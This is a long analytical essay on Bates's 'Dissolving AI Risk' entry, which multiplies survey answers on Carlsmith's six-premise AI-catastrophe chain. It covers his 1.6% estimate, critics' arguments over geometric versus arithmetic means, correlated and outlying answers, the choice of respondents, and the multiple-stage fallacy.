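He cared more about the spread than about any of the averages. In his text, about 38% of the products fall into the lowest category of risk and another 13% or so fall between that category and 3%, so about half are below the fund's 3% line. Around 5% are at 50% or higher. Forum readers discussing the results quoted 33.2% for the share below 1% and 7.6% for the share above 35%. If the lowest category means risks below 1%, the 38% and the 33.2% do not agree. His main claim does not depend on which is right, because it concerns the share below 3%, which he repeatedly gives as about half.

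Bates called each product a possible world and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk one. But the 51% is the share of random combinations of other people's opinions that come out below 3%. It describes the world only if the respondents' answers are a fair picture of how alignment and the other premises might turn out. Bates acknowledged that his headline result was really about what "AI-interested rationalists" believe, after correcting for the lopsided spread, and that it would be wrong to whatever degree they are. The result is odd even as a statement of their beliefs, since the same people gave an average about fourteen times as high when asked directly.

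He then looked for the questions that best separated low-risk products, below 3%, from high-risk ones, above 35%. Answers on incentives hardly differed between the two groups, because almost everyone expected strong incentives. Alignment difficulty separated the groups better, since many low-risk products included an answer of 20% or less on that question and almost no high-risk ones did. Answers on misuse and disempowerment differed most. Bates concluded that research on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI would do most to show which kind of world we are in. He thought that if the probability of containment was about 60% or higher, the world was very likely a safe one.

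Part of this pattern is arithmetic. The product of the six answers can exceed 35% only if every answer does, and their geometric mean must be above about 84%. Any question that many respondents answered below 35% will therefore separate the two groups, whatever it is about. The result still has some use because it identifies the questions where disagreement among Bates's respondents mattered for the total, but it does not show whether any of those questions can be settled.

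### The checks

Bates ran the simulation on other data to see whether the result depended on his survey. He had planned two of these analyses in advance, and both produced distributions with the same lopsided shape.

In the first, he used only the 14 experts. The products of their probabilities were the most evenly spread of the three sets and had the highest geometric mean of odds. In the second, he took the probabilities of Carlsmith and the reviewers, set the timelines premise to 100%, and multiplied the odds of every other answer by 1.5. He admitted that this factor has no theoretical basis. He chose it because it raised the average risk to the Future Fund's 15%. With these changes, Carlsmith's own 40% becomes 50%, his 80% becomes 85.7%, and his overall risk comes to 15.2%. The geometric mean of odds for this data set was between the survey's 1.6% and the experts' figure.

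In both analyses, however, only 35% to 40% of the products were below 3%, compared with about half for the full survey. The conclusion Bates most wanted readers to remember, that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, therefore holds narrowly for only one of his three data sets. He had chosen the full survey as his main case before seeing the results, and said it would be dishonest to promote one of the others afterwards. He also preferred it to the experts' answers because there was no objective test of who counted as an expert, and because the whole group's average was closer to the fund's 15%.

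Bates ran three further checks. The first applied his method to the unadjusted answers of Carlsmith and the reviewers, which removed any dependence on his questionnaire. Low-risk products again far outnumbered high-risk ones, so the effect isn't peculiar to his 42 volunteers. But the reviewers' data had its own extreme answers. If he drew only from the plain numbers in the spreadsheet, Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty or 0.5% for disempowerment would turn up in roughly a fifth of the runs, and either one would put a product well below 1%.

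For the second check, Bates generated 20 versions of each of Carlsmith's six point estimates, all within 1% of the original, to make sure that the procedure did not itself create low results. Drawing from these gave almost exactly Carlsmith's 5%. This was a sensible test, and it shows that the spreadsheet worked. But the three kinds of average are nearly equal when the inputs barely vary, so the test cannot show which one a reader should use when the inputs vary a lot.

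Last, he merged some of the steps to leave four, which made very low products rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean of odds.

### What Bates claimed for the result

He wrote that if AI risk really is a series of weighted coin tosses that must all land the same way, the conclusion is "mathematically inevitable" and people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the risk. In his closing section, he put the actual risk almost ten times lower than most experts think. He suggested that the experts had gone wrong because people are bad at reasoning about uncertain probabilities in their heads and tend to feel that several high numbers and one low number must add up to a middling chance.

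But he did not claim that the risk was negligible. He would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to save a stranger if it carried a 1.6% chance of killing him. As a health economist, he was used to judging measures by their cost-effectiveness, and he expected most AI safety work worth funding at a 15% risk to be worth funding at 1.6%. His estimate also covered only the loss of control over an AI, and so left out, for example, one country using AI to wage a genocidal war on others.

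He noted that the same simulation supports a gloomier reading. If half of the products are very low and the arithmetic mean is still near 10%, the other half must contain some very high ones. Someone who learned that we were not in a low-risk world would have to become much more worried. Bates therefore advised funders to spend more on finding out which world we are in, and to prepare separate plans for each. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to stay safe. In a low-risk one, they might treat AI as governments treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on trust and committing large resources only when an outbreak comes.

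Bates named three weaknesses that could affect the 1.6% figure. His respondents might be poor judges of AI risk. His method drew the answer to each question independently, which made it "incredibly brittle" if the answers were correlated. He gave the example of human brain emulation, which would make both the arrival of AGI and its alignment more likely. He had also found only one model structure to test, and he read it as assuming that people build a single AGI, although containing the first would not guarantee containing the next. He expected the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, a larger effort to map the arguments, to replace his numbers with better ones.

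The Future Fund never judged the essay as he had hoped. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the contest announcement saying it now seemed very unlikely that the prizes would be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) then held a smaller contest, which it called the "spiritual successor" to the fund's, with $225,000 in prizes for six winners. It accepted work first posted on or after 23 September 2022, partly to encourage people to share entries they had started for the earlier contest.

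Bates won one of the two third prizes, worth $25,000, in a contest with 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that they liked some entries for arguing crisply for conclusions they rejected. He did not say whether the judges agreed with the 1.6% estimate.

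## Why the result depends on which average is reported

The 5,000 products in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* have an arithmetic mean of 9.65% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. Several readers who commented on the essay accepted the simulated distribution but thought Bates had summarised it with the wrong number. The Future Fund had asked for fair betting odds, and these readers argued that the fair odds on an uncertain probability come from its arithmetic mean. By that measure, the simulation's result was 9.65%, too high to earn a prize.

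### Six premises at 30% or 90%

A small invented chain shows where the gap comes from. Suppose each of six premises deserves a probability of either 30% or 90%, with equal chance, and the value of one premise reveals nothing about the others. Each premise averages 60%, and six premises at 60% multiply to 4.7%. But no single run of a simulation contains a 60%. Each run contains some mixture of 30s and 90s, and its product depends only on how many of each there are. The 64 possible combinations are equally likely:

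| Premises at 30% | Combinations | Share of runs | Product | Contribution to the mean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 9.4% | 17.7% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 15 | 23.4% | 5.9% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 20 | 31.3% | 2.0% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 15 | 23.4% | 0.66% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 6 | 9.4% | 0.22% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.07% | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to 4.7%, the same as the product of the averages. The median run, with three premises at each value, gives 2.0%, as does the geometric mean of odds. The product is below the 4.7% mean in 42 of the 64 combinations (66%).

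Most runs end up low for the same reason as in Bates's survey. Compared with the average of 60%, a draw of 30% halves the product, while a draw of 90% raises it by only half. With three draws of each, the product is 42% of what six draws of 60% would give, or 2.0% instead of 4.7%.

The mean stays where it is because the few high products are much further above it than the many low ones are below it. With only two premises, the four equally likely products are 9%, 27%, 27% and 81%, and their mean is 36%. Three are below the mean, by 27, 9 and 9 points, and the fourth is 45 points above it. Each added premise is equally likely to be drawn as 30% or 90%, so on average it leaves 60% of a run's product, whatever that product is so far. In the six-premise chain, the 34% of runs with at most two low draws account for 83% of the mean.

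Anyone who wants the arithmetic mean can therefore calculate it without a simulation, and for Bates's survey it is 9.74%. Simulation is useful for finding the median, the spread and the share of runs below 3%. Bates's explanation of why low draws matter so much is correct for those figures, but it is not a reason to lower the mean.

### Betting on an uncertain chance

The most detailed reply came from a commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in running or judging the contest. The commenter first imagined a coin that is equally likely to have a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The sensible probability of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two means don't add up to 100%.

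This objection did not apply, because Bates had averaged odds, not probabilities. The odds in the example are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, and their geometric mean is 1 to 1, or 50%. The essay had mostly used only the phrase "geometric mean", and Bates changed the wording throughout after the exchange.

The commenter's next example also counts against the odds version. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and nobody knows which. A player wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. Should anyone play?

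In 200 such games, each with a new coin B, the chance of winning would be 49% in about 100 games and 1% in the other 100. The player would win about 49 of the first group and one of the second, or 25% of all the games. Those 50 wins would bring in $4,000 and the 150 losses would take away $3,000, for an average profit of $5 per game. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.0985 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 9.0%. The comment gave 9.85%, which is the odds rather than the probability. The game is worth playing at any probability above 20%, so a player who believed 9.0% would expect to lose about $11 per game and would refuse a profitable bet.

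The example leaves out the option of examining coin B first, which would be worth paying for. But the fair price for someone who must decide now depends only on the arithmetic mean.

Another commenter made the same point more generally. Someone who is 40% sure that a candidate has a 70% chance of re-election, and 60% sure that the chance is 45%, believes that the candidate has a 55% chance overall. The arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each value is, combines the possible probabilities into one. The average of several probabilities is itself a probability, so the Fermi paradox is a poor comparison here.

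The same commenter pointed out that Bates's own distribution implies an overall risk above 1.6%. The risk exceeds 35% in 7.6% of worlds, so the overall risk must be more than 7.6% × 35% ≈ 2.7%, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

The commenter then asked Bates to say whether most respondents were wrong about the individual premises or the risk was much higher than 1.6%. Bates answered that the respondents were wrong. He thought their mistake was giving single probabilities when they were uncertain, and that in a chain of premises this uncertainty pulls the result down.

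This reply works only if the respondents' answers were not already averages. Someone who is unsure whether a premise deserves 30% or 90% should answer 60%, which already accounts for the uncertainty. Six such answers multiply to 4.7%, which needs no further correction if the uncertainties are independent. In another exchange, Bates said he read the published estimates as "most likely" values, like the estimated benefit of a cancer drug. The drug may look 50% better than its rivals even though the trial can't rule out that it is no better. If respondents did answer that way, each answer would need to be replaced with that person's own average, which the survey did not collect.

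### Pooling forecasters who disagree

The argument so far assumes that one of the values in the distribution is the true chance. The case for the geometric mean of odds instead assumes that several people have each considered all their evidence and reached different probabilities. Their estimates are then partial evidence about the same event, and none need be exactly right.

Jaime Sevilla, who has compared ways of combining forecasts, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default in that situation. This is partly because the arithmetic mean hardly distinguishes a 99% forecast from a 99.99% forecast, even though the second implies being wrong a hundred times less often. Bates gave the same reason for using the geometric mean of odds on his survey answers.

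The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after an update on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters give an event 10% and 50%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 25%. Evidence then arrives that is twice as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not, which doubles everyone's odds. The pooled 25% rises to 40%. If the forecasters update first, to 18.2% and 66.7%, and pool afterwards, the result is also 40%. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities the order matters, since pooling first gives 46.2% and updating first gives 42.4%.

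An opponent replied that the evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. The forecaster who said 50% gave the evidence a higher probability than the forecaster who said 10% did, and so deserves more weight once it has appeared. With the weights adjusted this way, the arithmetic mean is 46.2% whether we average or update first.

Sevilla also cites two large comparisons of forecasts in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. But the forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that supplied one of the data sets, used to be underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. Averaging odds tends to produce more extreme results than averaging probabilities, so it would have helped them for that reason alone. To test this, Sevilla pushed both averages further from 50%, each by the amount that suited it best. The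 geometric mean of odds still did better on a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but the two were level on the more forgiving Brier score, which is based on squared errors. This is some support for pooling people's forecasts this way, but it comes from questions that have resolved, unlike those in Carlsmith's chain.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the opposite position. It begins with someone who would bet on a claim at odds of 1 to 99 and against it at odds of 1 to 9, so believes its probability is between 1% and 10%. The same problem arises for someone who has heard these two figures from two experts and can't tell which to trust. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 5.5%.

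Averaging odds is also a problem when a question has more than two answers. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to an AI takeover, 10% to a disaster caused by people misusing AI, and 10% to neither, while another gives 10%, 80% and 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each outcome gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. Rescaling them fixes the total, but the result then depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. The arithmetic means of the probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%, which add up to 100%.

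Toby Ord, one of the three researchers whose method Bates borrowed, was among those who objected to Sevilla's general recommendation. In an example from that discussion, one surveyor says a rented flat has a 50% chance of collapsing each night and another says 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds gives a risk of about 0.00003%, low enough to make staying seem safe, but nobody should sleep there. If one surveyor is right and the other is badly wrong, the chance of collapse is about 25%. A defender of the geometric mean can reply that the arithmetic mean gives alarmists too much weight. If one forecaster in ten says 90%, the average can't fall below 9%, however confident and well informed the other nine are.

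Sevilla makes an exception for estimates that come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, for which he recommends the arithmetic mean. One of Bates's critics quoted this passage under the essay. Since Bates described his products as possible worlds, and we live in only one world, the exception seems to apply to them.

Bates recognised this as the source of the disagreement. He wondered whether his products were still "forecast-y", which would favour the geometric mean of odds, or had become more like outcomes, which would favour the arithmetic mean. The problem with treating them as forecasts is that a product need not be anybody's forecast, and respondents' direct forecasts of the whole risk averaged 23.2%. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then pooling the products also gives a low figure, so a defender of 1.6% has to explain why such a product represents a respondent's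 view better than their direct forecast.

### A Squiggle script and the two averages

The FTX Foundation commenter wanted to use both averages, first combining the experts' estimates for each premise with the geometric mean of odds, then describing the remaining uncertainty about each premise as a distribution, calculating the distribution of the final product, and betting on its arithmetic mean. Applied to the survey, the first step alone gives Bates's 18.7%. Adding uncertainty would lower this, but if the added spread matched the respondents' disagreement, the result would be near 10%, not 1.6%.

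The commenter linked a short script to show how far apart the averages can be. It is written in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain quantities, and multiplies two independent quantities, each with a median of 1%. These represent two premises on which experts have given odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10. The commenter reported that the arithmetic mean of the product was about twice its geometric mean, and that the gap would widen with each uncertain premise added.

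The script understates the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means, which makes the commenter's point look weaker than it is. The three forecasts spread by a factor of about 6.5 to either side of the middle one, as the commenter says. This is a standard deviation of 0.82 in powers of ten, but the script enters 0.82 into a function that expects natural logarithms, where it corresponds to a factor of only 2.3. The script therefore gives an arithmetic mean of 1.4% for one premise. Drawing directly from the three forecasts gives 3.4% for one premise and, for the product of two premises, an arithmetic mean about twelve times the geometric mean.

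No standalone Squiggle version of Carlsmith's six premises appears to have been published. The closest simulation in the discussion is a generic one by another commenter, which multiplies six numbers drawn at random between 10% and 90%. If all values in that range are equally likely, the arithmetic mean of the product is 1.6% and the geometric mean is 0.7%. The 1.6% matches Bates's headline figure by coincidence, because it is an arithmetic mean and comes from inputs that average 50%.

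### What the simulated worlds differ in

Bates told his critics that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and was not sure there was a principled reason for choosing either average. He said that an essay which merely found a new way of averaging would be close to sophistry. He objected mainly to the fund's reliance on averages at all, because a choice suited to the average case may suit none of the actual cases.

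He gave a more practical example. A buyer hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and takes out expensive insurance. A builder then says that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance of fire each year because he did bad work, while other houses have about a 1% chance. The buyer should now find out who wired the house. If it was Smith, the buyer should sell the house or replace the wiring, and if it wasn't, ordinary precautions are enough. Expensive insurance, which suited a 10% risk, is not the best response in either case.

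This is a good reason to care about more than the average, but it does not make the average wrong. Until the buyer learns who wired the house, the chance of a fire this year is the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely it is that Smith did the wiring. The case for looking beyond the average also depends on knowing what separates the dangerous houses from the safe ones. The critics asked what separates Bates's low-risk worlds from his high-risk ones.

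One of them illustrated the problem with urns. Chance first picks an urn, and then a ball from that urn, and the ball is dangerous 10% of the time overall. Three different arrangements all fit this description:

1. Half the urns have a 9.9% chance of giving a dangerous ball, and half have a 10.1% chance.
2. Half have a 1% chance, and half have a 19% chance.
3. Nine in ten have a 0.1% chance, and one in ten has a 99.1% chance.

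How much people can reduce the danger in each arrangement depends on whether they can influence which urn is picked. If they can only change an urn after it is picked, the third arrangement looks unpromising, because most urns are already safe and the rest may be impossible to fix. But if they can influence the pick, the third is the best case, because replacing a bad urn with a good one removes nearly all the danger. So knowing that most urns are safe doesn't settle whether the work is worthwhile.

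The survey leaves the same question open. Suppose a quarter of respondents think there is almost no chance that alignment will prove much harder than building attractive misaligned systems, and the rest are almost certain that it will. They might disagree about a fixed fact, such as how hard the technical problem is. Then one more researcher might make little difference, because the problem is either easy or hopeless. But they might instead disagree about who will be able to build AGI. If anyone can, many developers will have no safety staff and will fail to align their systems, whereas if only a few rich laboratories can, they might find alignment easy. Governments could influence who builds AGI by restricting access, so the same answers would make work on reducing the risk look valuable.

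A third critic compared two people who both give humanity a 50% chance of surviving AI. The first believes that survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Bates's procedure treats their answers identically, although only the second person thinks we could be in either a low-risk world or a high-risk one.

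The simulated worlds therefore differ in whose answers the computer drew. Treating a run as a possible world assumes that some undiscovered fact makes the drawn answers right. Bates's advice to find out which world we live in depends on such a fact. One may exist for some premises, but his survey did not ask what it would be.

Bates agreed that deciding what to do about the risk would require a different model. That model would have to estimate how much a given effort lowers the chance of catastrophe, for example from 21% to 16%.

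## Correlated answers, outliers and the choice of respondents

Other replies to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concerned the answers used in the simulation. Bates usually multiplied answers from several people to get each of his 5,000 products. Some commenters objected that this hides correlations between one person's answers and gives a few very low answers too much influence. Another thought that the choice of people to survey mattered more than how Bates analyzed their answers.

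### An optimist and a pessimist

One commenter imagined two equally credible people. The optimist gives each of the six premises 10%, for an overall risk of 0.0001%. The pessimist gives each premise 99%, for an overall risk of about 94%. The arithmetic mean of the two overall risks is 47%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 0.4%.

Bates's method would pick one of the two people at random for each premise. The average draw is then 54.5%, so the arithmetic mean of the mixed products is 54.5% to the sixth power, or 2.6%. This is far below the original pair's mean of 47% because the pessimist's 94% is now one of 64 possible products instead of one of two.

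Averaging the two original products assumes that one of the two people is right about everything. Mixing their answers assumes that each is equally likely to be right about each premise separately, so in 78% of the mixtures each person is right about two, three or four premises. The commenter thought that someone who is more optimistic on all six premises probably expects AI to develop differently, and that alignment researchers do differ in this way.

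The commenter added that we should trust a person's other answers less if that person turns out to be wrong about the first premise. In the example, if the first premise comes true, the pessimist, who gave it 99%, should get about 91% of the weight, and the combined probability of the second premise rises from 54.5% to 91%. Adjusting the weights after every premise gives 47% for the whole chain. Carlsmith's later premises all assume that the earlier ones are true, so the calculation should include this adjustment, which independent draws leave out.

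Bates called this the strongest argument against his method. He still preferred 0.4% as a summary of the two views, since the arithmetic mean treats the optimist's 0.0001% as about 1%. He also doubted that correlation was a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, and the commenter agreed that the argument was mainly against assuming independence. In the essay, Bates described early experiments that drew whole distributions instead of single answers. He concluded that correlation did not invalidate the method, but that fixing the problem would take a better statistician.

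### Testing independence on the survey

Another commenter suggested testing whether people's answers to different questions are related by comparing products that each use one person's six answers with products that mix answers from many people. If the answers are unrelated, the two sets of products should have similar distributions. Bates found that the respondents' own products had an arithmetic mean of 17.3% and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3%, against 9.65% and 1.6% for the mixed products.

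The gap between the arithmetic means measures how much the answers rise and fall together. For two premises, the average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when people who answer high on one premise tend to do so on the other. Mixing removes the covariance. A few missing answers also affect the comparison, but probably not by much, since they account for only about a tenth of a percentage point elsewhere in Bates's results.

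Bates estimated that mixing might lower the result by about half, and thought this tolerable when people's estimates differ by a factor of ten. Mixing actually lowers the arithmetic mean by 44% and the geometric mean of odds by 30%. But the drop in the arithmetic mean was important for the Future Fund's question, because it takes the result from 17.3%, slightly above the fund's own 15%, to 9.65%, well below it. Mixing would have a similar effect on the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, lowering the average product for the nine who answered all six questions from 11.2% to 5.6%.

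Bates also published a table of the correlations between answers to each pair of questions. There was more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving alignment difficulty, and more of it was positive than negative. He accepted this as some evidence that certain people are generally optimistic. But he thought his method could handle this correlation, because merging steps to reduce their number to four had hardly changed the geometric mean of odds.

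That check was almost certain to pass. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the geometric mean of the products' probabilities is the same whether the six answers in each product come from one person or from six. For the optimist and the pessimist, it is 0.097% either way. The geometric mean of odds can change, because odds grow much faster than probabilities near 100%, but few products in the survey were high enough for this to matter much. Even merging all six steps, which gives each respondent's own product, raises the geometric mean of odds only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Correlation has a much larger effect on the arithmetic mean, which Bates didn't report for the merged version.

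One critic found the correlation table unconvincing, arguing that Bates should have correlated the logarithms of the answers. The answers are multiplied together, so the ratios between them matter, and an ordinary correlation gives little weight to the tenfold difference between 1% and 10%.

The commenter who proposed the test thought the right procedure depended on why the answers were correlated. Mixing might remove an error if some people simply tend to give high numbers and others low ones, but it removes information if the premises are connected in reality. Bates knew of no work that made a strong theoretical case for a link between any two premises, although Carlsmith had suggested in 2021 that views on alignment difficulty and on the later premises may be correlated. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't collect respondents' reasons for their numbers.

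### A few very low answers

Bates counted how many answers below 10% each of his 42 respondents had given:

| Answers below 10% | Respondents | Low answers from this group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 5 |
| Two | 2 | 4 |
| Three | 2 | 6 |
| Four | 1 | 4 |

Three people therefore gave more than half of the 19 low answers. If the 19 had been scattered at random, about 13 people would have given exactly one, and probably nobody would have given three or more. Bates agreed that the low answers clustered but still concluded that low-risk worlds were more likely than high-risk ones.

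Mixing spreads the clustered answers over more products. Only ten of the respondents' own products (24%) contain a low answer, compared with at least 37% of mixed products. One commenter noted that a respondent who gives three extreme answers affects one in 42 of the respondents' own products, but about three in 42 of the mixed ones.

Suppose that nine people in a group of ten answer 90% to every question, and the tenth answers 1% to three questions and 90% to the rest. Nine people's products are 53%, the tenth's is nearly zero, and the arithmetic mean is 47.8%. After mixing, 27% of the products contain at least one 1% answer, which puts them below 1%, and the mean falls to 38.9%. When all three 1% answers are in the same product, the second and third barely lower the mean, but mixing can spread them across different products and bring each of those below 1%.

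The same commenter asked whether Bates had tried leaving out the most extreme 10% of answers to each question. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, had dropped the highest and lowest of seven forecasts for each step when it estimated the risk of nuclear war. The commenter saw a stronger case for dropping extreme answers here, because Samotsvety relies on skilled forecasters, whereas some of Bates's volunteers might have given little thought to AI risk, disliked the six-step format or answered in a hurry.

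Bates ran the test and found that the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7% and that extremely low products became much rarer. He said he had dropped the lowest 10% of estimates, or about four answers per question. Another commenter asked whether he had dropped the highest answers too, but the thread contains no reply. If he dropped only low answers, the result was bound to rise, and the test shows how heavily the 1.6% depends on them but not what trimming both ends would give.

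According to Bates, dropping the lowest answers left only the disempowerment question with answers that differed by a factor of ten or more, so the method's usual effect no longer really applied. He called this an important limitation he had overlooked. He was unsure whether dropping the answers was justified, because that depends on whether anyone knows the other five probabilities to within a factor of ten.

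The commenter thought that people more or less did, since a convincing argument that any one of Carlsmith's premises deserved less than 10% would probably have won the fund's main prize. Bates found this a radical claim and answered with his example of the cancer drug. But a drug that is 50% better than its rivals differs from one that is no better by a factor of only 1.5, so the example doesn't show that uncertainty by a factor of ten is normal.

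Some of the extreme values also depended on Bates's choice to replace every answer of 0% with 1%. Replacing those answers with 0.1% would have lowered the geometric mean of odds further.

### Who answered

The commenter who thought the choice of respondents mattered most expected the general public to give lower numbers than people who worry about AI. The commenter's main comparison, however, was with a survey that gave much higher numbers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

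The lowest answer to either question was 1.9%. The averages were about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Any average must be between the lowest and highest values, so no way of averaging these answers could give 1.6%.

The comparison is loose, because Bensinger's questions covered more than a takeover by AI, set no deadline and did not assume that anyone builds AGI. One respondent was unsure whether to count a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still. Bensinger also warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that knowing he thought the risk was high might have influenced some respondents. But his respondents were less alarmed than he had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical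 problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations (58%) gave more than 10% on his first question, which he considered reasonably close to that claim.

The results of other surveys also depended on whom they asked. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reported on a questionnaire sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, of whom 75 replied. One of its organisers gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for existential catastrophe caused by AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* described a survey from 2012–2014 in which people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of such a catastrophe at around 20%, and technical AI researchers at around 7%. Individual experts can differ almost as much as the commenter's optimist and pessimist. *Why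 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

Bates agreed that the choice of respondents greatly affected the headline figure. He expected his own sample, drawn from people interested in existential risk, to overstate the danger, and said that almost all of them thought the risk was higher than 1.6%. But he argued that his main finding, the lopsided distribution, did not depend on whom he asked, because it required only that some estimates differ by a factor of ten. He compared his respondents to the researchers who had overestimated the number of alien civilisations because they ignored their uncertainty.

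The outlier test weakens this defence, because the spread depends on who answers. In Bates's survey, dropping about a tenth of the answers removed most of the spread. Another sample of 42 people might easily include nobody like the three respondents who gave ten of the low answers, or six such people.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

The table below separates the choices that lead from one figure to the other. In the column for the geometric mean of odds, most of the fall comes from the order of the calculation, before any answers are mixed. Near-certain answers raise the average for a question, but a person's product stays low if it also contains a low answer. The optimist and the pessimist show the same effect. The geometric mean of their odds on each premise gives 76.8%, and six premises at 76.8% multiply to 20.6%, but the geometric mean of the odds of their two products gives 0.4%.

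In the arithmetic column, the same change of order raises the figure, and mixing the respondents' answers then lowers it again. The choice of average matters most when each respondent's own answers are multiplied together, where the result is 17.3% or 2.3% depending on the average used. When answers from different respondents are mixed, the result is 9.65% or 1.6%.

| Calculation | Choice changed from the row above | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
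|---|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply | Starting point | 18.7% | 9.74% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average the products | Order of pooling | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Multiply answers drawn from different respondents, then average the products | Mixing respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| The same, without the lowest 10% of answers | Outliers | About 7% | Not reported |

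## Whether a chain of six steps understates the risk

Critics who argue over averages and respondents take Carlsmith's six premises as given, but others object to the chain itself. They think that splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying the probabilities tends to understate the risk, whoever supplies the estimates.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at about 52% each multiply to 2%, though 52% doesn't look like a bold prediction for any single stage. Trump won the nomination the next year. That alone doesn't prove Silver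 wrong, since 2% events sometimes happen, but Yudkowsky was criticizing the method.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, looks at the same race in late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance. That could mean an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Without the market, such numbers might have sounded overconfident. But people who refuse to give numbers like these can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages, since even ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%.

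Yudkowsky ends *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by advising readers to avoid this style of reasoning altogether. He singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and agreed that people can misuse the method.

Yudkowsky's advice goes too far, because multiplying any number of conditional probabilities gives the right answer if the probabilities are right. The fallacy comes from the numbers people tend to supply and from what they leave out of the chain.

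### Carlsmith's three cautions

Carlsmith's 2021 report cited Yudkowsky and Kaufman and listed three ways his chain might mislead. The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. They may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities, so that every extra premise lowers the final estimate.

Any chain of this kind can miss routes to catastrophe. The product counts only the worlds in which every premise is true, so it is a lower bound on the total risk if the premises have the right probabilities. Carlsmith accepted this and gave examples. Someone might deploy a misaligned system that doesn't look attractive to deploy, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He thought such cases added little, and said he would feel much less worried, at least for the next fifty years,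 if he learned that one of his premises was false. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% for the chain to about 35–40% when he counted every existential catastrophe involving AI. That wider category also includes misuse, so the size of the correction depends partly on which risk one wants to estimate.

Failing to condition each estimate on the earlier stages can have a much larger effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages, and a weak one has a 20% chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 34%. If the forecaster uses 34% for all six stages, the chance of surviving them all comes to 0.15%. But surviving the first stage is evidence of strength, so the estimate should rise to 57% for the second stage and 78% for the third. Updating this way at every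 stage gives a total of 10.6%, about seventy times higher.

AI risk may work the same way. If systems have already deceived their developers and done a trillion dollars of damage, alignment is probably harder than people thought, and the later premises should get higher probabilities. However, the same damage might frighten governments into acting, which would lower the chance of disempowerment. A forecaster who forgot about that reaction would overstate the risk. Failing to condition properly on the earlier premises therefore lowers the estimate only if early failures, on balance, make the later steps more likely.

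Forecasters' tendency to avoid extreme probabilities can also make the final estimate too high or too low. The table shows the effect of moving a forecaster's probability for each of six premises halfway from the correct value to 50%.

| Right value for each premise | Right product | Answer given | Product of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 70% | 11.8% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 55% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 40% | 0.4% |

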